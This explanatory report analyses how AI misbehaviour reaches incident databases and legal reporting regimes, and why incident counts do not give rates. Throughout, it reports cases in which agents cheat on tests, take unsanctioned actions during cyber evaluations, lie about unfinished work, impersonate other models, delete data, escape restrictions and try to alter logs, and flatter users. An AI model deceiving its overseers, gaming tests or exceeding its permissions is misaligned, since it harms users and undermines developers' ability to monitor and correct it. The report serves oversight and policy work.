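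Even the rates are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol, but they assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them, so misbehavior in one run made it easier in later ones. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. If Mythos 5 got more of those runs than Sol, part of the gap between the models comes from the misconfiguration.

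### Thousands of occurrences and one record

The gap between occurrences and records is much larger for a chatbot in daily use. The following calculation is hypothetical, except for the number of users, which is ChatGPT's from April 2025. Suppose 500 million people each have two conversations a week, and in one conversation out of 100,000 the chatbot talks someone into a decision that seriously hurts them:

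500,000,000 × 2 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 cases a week

An editor who spent 15 minutes on each case would need 2,500 hours to record one week's cases, which is more than a year of full-time work. That week would also produce over five times as many cases as the AI Incident Database has collected since it began. Instead, a journalist would probably find one of these users, and an editor would create a record and file later articles under it. If the developer then made the behavior ten times rarer, the database would still have one record, even though the behavior would still hurt 1,000 people a week.

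The database's editors call this problem multiplicity in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). They point out that even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of people when a language model has millions of users.

Paeth and colleagues also discuss harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. In their example, Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the effect on the public could still be serious. Sycophancy could work the same way. A chatbot that makes one person slightly too sure of a bad opinion has hardly injured them, but one that does this to a large part of the population might do a lot of damage.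 The editors accept incidents of this kind, though Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare with others.

Incidents can also be hard to date. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. They could not say exactly when the incident started, or when it ended for families whose children had gone into foster care. An editor could treat the scandal as one event or as one event per family. The GPT-4o update has a release date, but a record with only that date would not show that OpenAI's models may have flattered users to some degree before the update and after its rollback.

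### Variants and rules for merging reports

In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed filing repeats of an incident as "variants" of the first. They reasoned that if someone reported every mistake a facial recognition system made at a checkpoint, processing each one by hand would quickly overwhelm the editors. A variant involves the same AI system and the same causes as a known incident, and similar harms. It gets its own number after that of the original, so the second variant of Incident 1633 would be AIID:1633.2.

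McGregor and colleagues proposed variants partly for generative models, which can cause thousands of incidents that nobody reports. They hoped to gather variants into large sets of inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test later systems on them. This could work well for sycophancy. Given a thousand conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion, a developer could give the same prompts to the next model and measure how often it does the same. The conversations themselves would not show how common the behavior is.

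However, a variant is still an incident, so it must involve harm or near harm, and it must belong to an earlier incident. Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation probably meets neither condition. The requirement that the system be the same is also hard to apply to products that change every few weeks. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. When a new version flatters people as the old one did, an editor has to decide whether it is still the same system. If the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two incidents as related.

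Collecting more variants doesn't produce a rate either, because every variant is a failure. An incident database would never include AISI's other 112 runs, in which no agent took unsanctioned action.

The rules for merging reports have a similar limit. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to put all reports of the same event under one number, even if later reports add victims. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident when the actors, tools, targets and objective are the same. Part of the campaign can have its own record if, for example, it has a separate date or victim that people might want to look up. The attempt to insert malicious code during AISI's tests might qualify, so the tests would count as two incidents instead of one, 10 or 19. The editors are right to choose whatever makes the events easiest to find, but the number of records is then a poor measure of how often the behavior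 occurred.

Under the guide, a study that reports a tendency without identifying particular cases is an issue, the database's less prominent category. If researchers found that a chatbot endorsed 30% of its users' false beliefs, their study would be an issue. A news story about one user who lost money on the chatbot's advice would be an incident, even though the study would be far better evidence about the model.

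### Why counts need a denominator

Suppose a chatbot appears in four incidents during 100 million conversations, and its successor in eight during 400 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate per conversation has halved. Someone who had only the incident records would conclude that the newer model was worse.

Researchers who study driverless cars have dealt for years with incident counts that are hard to compare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the crash reports that American regulators collect. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash, and several reports can describe the same crash, so the totals do not show whose cars are safer. A study of Waymo could make a stronger comparison with human drivers because it had the distance driven, 7.14 million miles. The AI Incident Database also uses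 a denominator when it cites aviation as an example of progress, noting that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

Lin and colleagues add that rates can be compared only when the conditions are similar. Waymo's miles must be compared with human driving in similar places and on similar roads. Most chatbot conversations give the model no reason to disagree with anyone, so the number of conversations is a poor equivalent of miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure more usefully as "the opportunity for harm to occur". This suggests measuring sycophancy only over conversations in which the user is wrong or asks for a judgment, and test gaming only over runs in which the test has a loophole.

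Outsiders usually don't know how many conversations a model has had, though its developer does. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research* (2025) gives this as a reason nobody can infer the probability of an incident from incident data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the audit data of the organisations that deploy the systems. Those organisations have an interest in a low rate, so outsiders would need some way to check the figures.

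*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a way to work without such data. It divides counts from the AI Incident Database by estimates of exposure, corrects for late reports, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes from bursts of public attention. This may work for harms that reach the news fairly reliably, but it is less promising for flattery, which users often enjoy and seldom report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats the databases' totals only as a lower bound on harm, and accepts that the evidence sometimes won't support even a rough estimate. Monthly counts of posts on X need the same caution. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a whole campaign one record and says it does not estimate prevalence.

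### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Tests avoid much of this difficulty because the evaluator chooses the number of runs. In a separate study published in July 2026, AISI measured how often models cheated on its cyber evaluations. AISI defined cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that serves the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

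Sol cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.5 and slightly less often than GPT-5.4. But with 475 runs per model, the margin of error on each difference is about four percentage points, even if the runs were independent. The study therefore can't show whether Sol cheats more or less often than either predecessor, and a handful of incident reports would be even weaker evidence.

METR's finding that Sol cheated unusually often doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the two organizations used different tasks. Sol's figures also vary within AISI's work, from 12.6% for cheating to 3% for unsanctioned action on the live internet, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the behavior and the test.

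OpenAI made a larger comparison for GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. Incident counts cannot provide this kind of evidence, but it comes from the developer, and OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

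### The fields a rate would need

A record of a tendency would need at least four fields that a record of an event can do without. AISI's 122 runs show what they might contain:

| Field | Entry for AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 43 for Mythos 5, with unsanctioned action in 9; 35 for Sol, with unsanctioned action in 1 |
| Conditions | Two cyber ranges, live internet access, some misconfigured prompts |
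| Model version | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber filters off |
| Detection method | A network alert, then automated and expert review of all runs |

A clean result from a test with few runs is weak evidence of good behavior. If a model misbehaves once in every thousand runs, there is only about an 11% chance of seeing it happen in 122 runs.

The conditions should include what the evaluator told the model. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. An evaluator who explained this might get a lower rate from the same model.

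Recording the exact model version would also keep readers from confusing models with similar names. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate in AISI's July study, at 7.8%, while Mythos 5 had the highest rate of unsanctioned action in the later tests. Someone who found both results under "Mythos" might think they were contradictory findings about one model.

The detection method can change the result most of all. AISI's first alert came from traffic through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and led the team to a malicious code submission in one run. A review of all the runs brought the total to 10. If AISI had stopped after the first discovery, it would have recorded 1 of 122. Asking the models would not have been a reliable substitute, because AISI found in the July study that they did not reliably report their cheating and often did not mention it in their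 chains of thought.

None of these fields requires a victim, and an evaluator such as METR or AISI could fill them in from its own logs. For ordinary chatbot use, the developer would have to sample conversations and publish how it chose and judged them. An event record would still be worth keeping alongside the rate, because the attempted attack on the open-source project counts the same in the rate as a much less serious action in another run.

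## How misbehavior reaches a reporting system, and what never does

AISI could search its test logs for misbehavior it had missed. Outside a test, somebody has to notice the behavior, recognize it as more than a glitch and tell whoever keeps the records. Damage prompts people to do all three, so harmless cases are more likely to go unrecorded.

### From the witness to the database

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a gym member in Australia who used OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The agent, apparently without the user's knowledge, removed another member from the waiting list for a morning class to get its own user a place. It later apologized but could not restore the other member's position. That member would probably have seen only that the list had changed. Only the user could tell that an agent had changed it, and the user had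 benefited.

Witnesses to other kinds of misbehavior are also badly placed to report it:

| Behavior | Most likely witness | What tends to stop a report |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering a user | The user | The user enjoys the reply or believes it |
| Gaming a test | The developer or evaluator running the test | Confidentiality, or the need to keep the test secret |
| Lying to a user about finished work | A user who checks the files | It looks like an ordinary bug |
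| Lying to another AI system | Whoever reads the agent's log | Often nobody reads it |

Companies also monitor their own systems. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers screen inputs and outputs in real time, run slower checks on whatever the first filter flags, and periodically review logs in bulk. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Automated monitors therefore miss many problems even when operators want to catch them. When a fault affects many users slightly, the company may not learn of it until some of them complain.

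Most users will complain to the company, if they complain to anyone. Their reports go into a support queue, and the company can fix the fault without outsiders hearing of it. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, but a user has to know they exist and think a lie that wasted ten minutes is worth reporting. Sidhu and colleagues also mention the police and the press, but both usually act only when there has been an injury or a loss.

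### What makes the news

Most public databases draw on incidents that journalists have already chosen to cover. The OECD's news monitor held about 18,100 incidents and hazards by early October 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker inherits any gaps in the AI Incident Database.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this selection favors events that are novel or emotive, that have a human story, or that involve serious and measurable harm such as a death. A case of a coding agent lying about a test run rarely has any of these features. They also find that a report can take months to appear in the databases.

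Their collection of posts from X shows how unevenly people pay attention to incidents. Of the 895 posts that met their standard of evidence, 112 were about one event, in which an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop. Six separate incidents in which Claude deleted somebody's data, including a database, a set of user accounts and a Downloads folder, got one post each.

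The email case appears to be Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database. If so, the database added it at least seven weeks after the event, because Atherton lists 1542 among the incidents added between May and July 2026.

### A search of X for scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy organization in London. They wanted a source that did not depend on news coverage, so they searched conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their broader term, "scheming-related", also covers concealment alone, and misaligned conduct that the model does not hide, such as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

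They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word linked to scheming or an expression of shock. Posts also needed an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. The paper describes the remaining 183,420 posts as transcripts, though many presumably contained only a picture and a complaint.

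Claude Opus 4.6 scored these posts from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Posts with no transcript were supposed to get 0. A post needed at least 5 to qualify, which required a screenshot or transcript that made a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. Posts with partial evidence or minor behavior could still qualify. Software then merged posts about the same event, and a check of the larger groups corrected some of its mistakes.

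| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software package, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

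Many of the deceptions were about work that a model had not done. An agent running a model from the Chinese company Moonshot failed to start Claude Opus when its user asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. A newspaper would probably not cover either story unless somebody had lost money.

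The method is less suited to test gaming and sycophancy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately doing badly on a test or pretending to be better aligned during training, and explain that both occur in settings ordinary users do not see. In their nearest example of test gaming, GPT-5.2 left all 567 questions of a test blank and then considered ways to fake having finished it. Their published list of 175 base search terms includes "cheat" and "reward hacking" but neither "sycophancy" nor "flatter", though they still found a few posts about ChatGPT reinforcing someone's paranoid delusions.

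### How many of the cases did harm

In their scoring prompt, Shaffer Shane and colleagues asked Claude to rate the harm in each post, from none to catastrophic, but they do not publish the totals. They write in the abstract that many of the behaviors led to harm, but in the findings that some incidents did, and that most of that harm was limited, minor or easy to reverse.

There were exceptions. Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The paper also includes a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot validated a man's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide.

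The more severe cases were the hardest to attribute to scheming. Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's drive after being told to clear the cache, but it may have misinterpreted the instruction. A database that selects incidents by how much damage they caused would include that case and leave out the agent that posed as Opus, although the impersonation is much better evidence about honesty.

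According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, though they do not give a figure. They blame the news bias, but the database's rules must explain part of the gap, since its editors would reject many of these cases as harmless even if someone submitted them from X.

### Whether the count is rising

The study's best-known result compares its first month with its last. Each of these "months" is 32 days long.

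| Measure | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the lower two rows to check whether incidents rose only because people were talking more about AI misbehaving. If so, incidents should have grown about as fast as the talk. They grew much faster, and the trend remained in a regression that controlled for the daily volume of both kinds of post.

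The sample is unrepresentative because everyone in it chose to post. X's users lean towards technology professionals, so the sample probably has too many coding agents and too few chatbots used in homes, schools and clinics. Employees with confidentiality duties cannot post. These biases rule out any estimate of how common the behavior is, but they do much less to weaken the claim that it occurs in ordinary use, because a few genuine cases are enough to show that it does.

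Some cases may not be genuine. The paper treats links to shared chats as impossible to doctor, but a screenshot can be fake or omit the part where the user provoked the model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report reactions to medicines. Nobody can confirm every report, but the regulator learns from patterns across them. The comparison is fair as long as someone follows up the patterns, and the centre looked into the background of only some of the cases from X posts.

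Automated scoring may also have let in false cases. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers picked those posts to include clear examples, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts qualified. Genuine cases are so rare that if Claude had wrongly passed just one screened post in 500, its mistakes would make up about 40% of the 895 and nearly all of those from the first month.

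That would make the total unreliable, but it would not explain the trend. At a constant error rate, the number of mistakes would have grown 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts, and could not have produced a 4.9-fold rise. The error rate itself would have had to rise, for example because people started posting longer and more dramatic screenshots.

Growth in use is harder to rule out, because both of the paper's checks measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and new versions of the main coding models followed through the winter. If people ran five times as many agents in February as in October, an unchanged rate of misbehavior would account for the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use among the possible causes and say that their method cannot reliably track models' tendencies. The companies have the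 usage figures that would settle the question.

The study is therefore strong evidence that agents deceive outside laboratories and that the existing databases miss most of this deception, but weak evidence that models have become more deceptive.

### The Observatory's count for July 2026

The centre now collects such posts continuously through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye reports that most of the incidents did no significant harm and that software developers posted most of this year's cases. Developers can compare what a coding agent claims with the commands it ran, which few other users can do.

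After nearly doubling, the count in July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day that the earlier study found between February 9 and March 12. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, the count fell in the spring and then returned to about its earlier level. According to the Russian article *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), the centre described the latest two months as the period with the most frequent incidents. This could still be true by calendar month if the earlier peak straddled February and March. The centre also cautioned, according to the article, that the count depends on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems.

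Press accounts also differ on what is getting worse. Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory rated a growing share of cases as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. The Russian article instead describes a growing share of cases with more serious consequences. Both may be rising, but readers of the Russian article would not learn that severity can refer to deception or misalignment rather than damage.

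The OECD's monitor then turned the coverage into a single record, labelled an incident. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) cites injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure. These harms probably did not come from the Observatory's cases. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays the Guardian's story about the Observatory, shows that the story also covered the breach of Hugging Face and the hacking during AISI's tests. If the monitor's software worked from a similar article, more than 300 mostly harmless cases were listed as an incident because the article also mentioned two harmful ones. The record has no tag for lying, although its summary mentions it.

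The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in May, June and July, covering every kind of AI harm, according to Atherton. The Observatory counted 464 cases of one kind in June and July alone. The two totals follow different entry rules, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, but most such posts clearly don't end up in the database.

### Findings that stay with the developer

X is of little use for behavior that only a company's own staff can see. Developers who publish such findings usually do so in a system card, a report released with a new model that describes its capabilities, testing and behavior. A card has room for a fuller account of an experiment than any incident form allows, and it can include behavior that harmed no one. But each company decides what to include and how to arrange it, so an analyst who wants every known case of test gaming has to read the cards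 one by one, and the companies may not use the same terms in the same sense.

Developers also normally publish a card when they release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its behavior in internal tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model was more deceptive than the previous version and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it described its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

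This is a clear case of harmless misbehavior with large consequences, since it stopped a commercial launch. The public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, but the article did not name them. An editor working from the coverage could record the model's name but little about the tests, because the coverage did not include the number of runs, any rates, or how OpenAI detected the false reports. Cards are usually published with a release, so a model that fails its tests badly enough may never get one.

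The details could have helped other developers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, but sometimes turned to outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. Any company that trains agents to persist may face the same trade-off. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline, and an explanation would be more useful to a shared database than the fact that the model deceived people.

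The second example had an outside party with an obvious interest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which Rai describes as an experimental model, opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Australia about it in September. Unauthorized access to health data could breach privacy rights, so the event arguably meets the OECD's definition of an incident even if nobody misused the files.

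About three months passed before the affected country heard about the incident. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has warned that it may find more incidents, so it may have discovered this one late. The delay therefore does not prove that the company knowingly withheld the information. If the agent had instead broken its limits on OpenAI's own servers, there would have been no one to notify, and the case could have stayed in a log.

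Earlier warnings about the Hugging Face breach stayed inside OpenAI too. According to Știrile ProTV, employees had seen signs of uncontrolled behavior in the company's most advanced agents weeks before the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cites OpenAI's July account, in which the company acknowledged that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the test environment and given up. Those attempts look like useful near misses now, though at the time they may have looked like evidence that a safeguard was working. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for this.

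### What a developer gains by filing

The OECD's form allows submissions from developers, and a company could already send the AI Incident Database an account of behavior like GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports.

Companies seem to have little incentive to report misbehavior. Writing a useful report takes engineers' time and may expose a secret test or a weakness that others could exploit. The report would also be public, and competitors, customers and lawyers can quote language like the Free Press Journal headline that called the shelved model "more deceptive than predecessor". Most of the benefit goes to rival developers, who learn about the failure without having to report their own.

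A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more misbehavior than one that barely tests them. If both report everything they find, the more thorough developer will look worse on incident counts.

Companies have reasons to be open about misbehavior. METR was reassured by what OpenAI told it about Sol's misbehavior, and a reputation for candor could help a company with regulators and business customers. A company that cancels a launch has to give some explanation. A company may also speak up because it expects a leak or wants to tell the story before a victim does. But a blog post, an interview or a system card serves all of these purposes, and lets the company choose the timing and wording. A standard form adds fixed fields and makes comparison easier, which mainly benefits people outside the company.

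A confidential exchange between developers might make them more willing to report misbehavior. Contributors would avoid publicity and get other companies' reports in return, but researchers and the public would see nothing unless someone published summaries. Reporting of harmful cases depends less on developers' goodwill, because victims can speak up. When misbehavior harms no one, outsiders can't tell a developer that withholds reports from one that has nothing to report.

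## What legal reporting duties add

Laws that require reporting can make developers report findings they would rather keep quiet. The EU and California have passed such laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Nearly all the events these laws cover involve injuries, deaths, large losses or breaches of rights. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer, which California's law covers in a clause that New York has adopted.

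### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results, which Sidhu and colleagues quote from Article 3(49):

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
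- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's list of harms but is stricter, because harm to health, property or the environment must be serious. Disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible, so a power cut that engineers fix the same evening might not qualify.

The item on fundamental rights has no such threshold, so it is the one most likely to cover deception that injures nobody. But it still requires a breach of the law. If a hiring system rejected women and made up reasons for doing so, the discrimination would make this a serious incident, whether or not the system lied about it.

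Providers of high-risk AI systems have to report these incidents. High-risk is a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and some AI components of medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the reporting rule, sets these deadlines:

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
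| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Providers must report sooner if they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident. If someone died, suspecting that the system caused the death is enough. Providers can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The report goes to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, which have seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission.

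Providers must then investigate, and they must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This rule applies only after a serious incident, but a similar one would be useful for misbehavior in general, because nobody can repeat a test on a model version that no longer exists.

The duty will have little practical effect for some time. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, ordinary chatbots and coding assistants will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

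Providers of some high-risk systems will also have a narrower duty. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that where equivalent reporting rules already exist, as for critical infrastructure, companies would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The same limit applies to medical devices. If a medical chatbot that counts as a device flattered a patient into skipping treatment, the provider would normally report the injury under the device rules. An analyst looking for sycophancy would then have to search the records of both regimes.

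The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the Article 73 duty. Providers have no duty to fill in the template until a serious incident has occurred, so "early" can only mean before further harm. Adding a field for deception would improve reports of harmful cases, but providers would still have no duty to report harmless ones.

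### The separate duty for general-purpose models

The European Commission excluded general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable general models, from that draft guidance. Article 55 of the AI Act has covered them separately since August 2025. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty fits the models in the four cases better, but it uses the same definition of a serious incident, so it covers the same four kinds of harm.

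Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to report when an incident began and ended, what harm it did and to whom, and the chain of events behind it. They also agree to provide a root cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, including near misses.

The Code therefore covers near misses, but only in reports on serious incidents. The first report doesn't have to include them. A signatory can add them in the updates it sends every four weeks until the incident is resolved, or in a final report up to 60 days after that. Suppose a company catches its model hiding failed tests in March, and in June the same behavior contributes to a death. Under the Code, the company would tell the AI Office about the March episode as part of its reporting on the death, possibly months after the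 death.

The root-cause analysis covers model behavior, since a company can hardly explain how its model caused harm without describing what the model did. The Code also names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, along with harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But a loss of control is not a serious incident unless it involves one of the listed harms.

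The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is its closest equivalent to a trigger based on conduct. These breaches include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The deadline applies when a company has established, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in causing the breach.

The AI Office could learn of harmless misbehavior faster through signatories' updates to their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. Either could include a finding about deception, but the company decides whether the finding is important enough to require an update.

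### California's clause on deceiving the developer

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since January 2026 they have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that the office must give the public a way to report.

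Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

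The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Each condition excludes many cases. A model that lies to a user, an outside evaluator or another company's AI is not deceiving its developer. The Future of Privacy Forum summarizes the clause as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards", which is broader than the law because a model can evade a safeguard openly.

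The exemption for evaluations covers a test that tempts a model to deceive its developer, but not a coding test in which the model does so unprompted. The exemption is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report the behavior that their safety tests are designed to find. But it also excludes some of the best evidence about how models compare.

The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The law sets no numerical threshold for "materially increased", and the developer makes the initial judgment. A coding agent that disables a log to hide a failed task has deceived its developer and weakened the developer's monitoring. People who expect different things from AI will disagree about how dangerous this is, as they do about OECD hazards, but here the answer determines whether the company has broken the law.

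New York's RAISE Act originally tied its definition of a safety incident to critical harm, meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition. Some deception must therefore be reported in New York even if it causes no injury, and the two states will collect incidents under the same definition.

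### The four cases under the two laws

The table below applies the EU's duty for general-purpose models and California's law as if both had been in force at the time and had covered every model involved. This overstates the laws' reach, because the GPT-4o update came before either duty applied.

| Case | EU serious incident? | California's deception clause? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Only if it led to serious harm, such as to a user's health | No, it misled users |
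| Sol in METR's evaluation | No, there was no listed harm | Probably not, it exploited METR's tests |
| Claude Code's request to Gemini | No known harm | No, it misled another company's model |
| Hugging Face breach | Probably, as serious harm to property | Arguable |

None of the cases clearly meets California's other conditions either, because nobody has linked them to a death, an injury or catastrophic damage.

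The Hugging Face breach could meet the deception clause because the agents escaped OpenAI's restrictions and some tried to alter their logs. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because the test measured hacking skill, not deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that Greenblatt found little sign that deceiving humans was one of the agents' goals, and that breaking in to cheat on a test is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The counterargument is that hundreds of agents attacked a real company together, which is much closer to a catastrophe than one agent hiding a mistake.

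Sol's public cheating probably falls outside the clause, but the clause might cover its attempt inside OpenAI to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If this happened in ordinary use and the aim was to keep the evidence from OpenAI, the main remaining question would be whether it demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

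In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado consider the related question of when one country should bring others into its response. They assessed the law as of April 2026 and proposed eight criteria. An official works through the criteria in order and escalates the case internationally, alerts other countries, or discards it.

Their framework skips the usual assessment of harm if any of these has happened:

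- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone or something has removed the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents

Gomez and Machado justify immediate escalation in such cases because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights but never learn what that person did with them. If the developer has to report only after an injury, as under California's clause on weights, it may never know that the duty applies.

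Public health already uses this approach. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever its severity, so officials don't have to predict how many people a case will infect. A list of reportable AI conduct could work the same way, as long as officials can recognize the conduct as reliably as doctors recognize smallpox, which is more realistic for missing model weights than for deception.

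A later criterion calls for an alert after a near miss if the averted harm would have been severe or catastrophic and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Sol's cheating and Claude Code's false request would probably not meet this criterion, because neither came close to causing severe harm.

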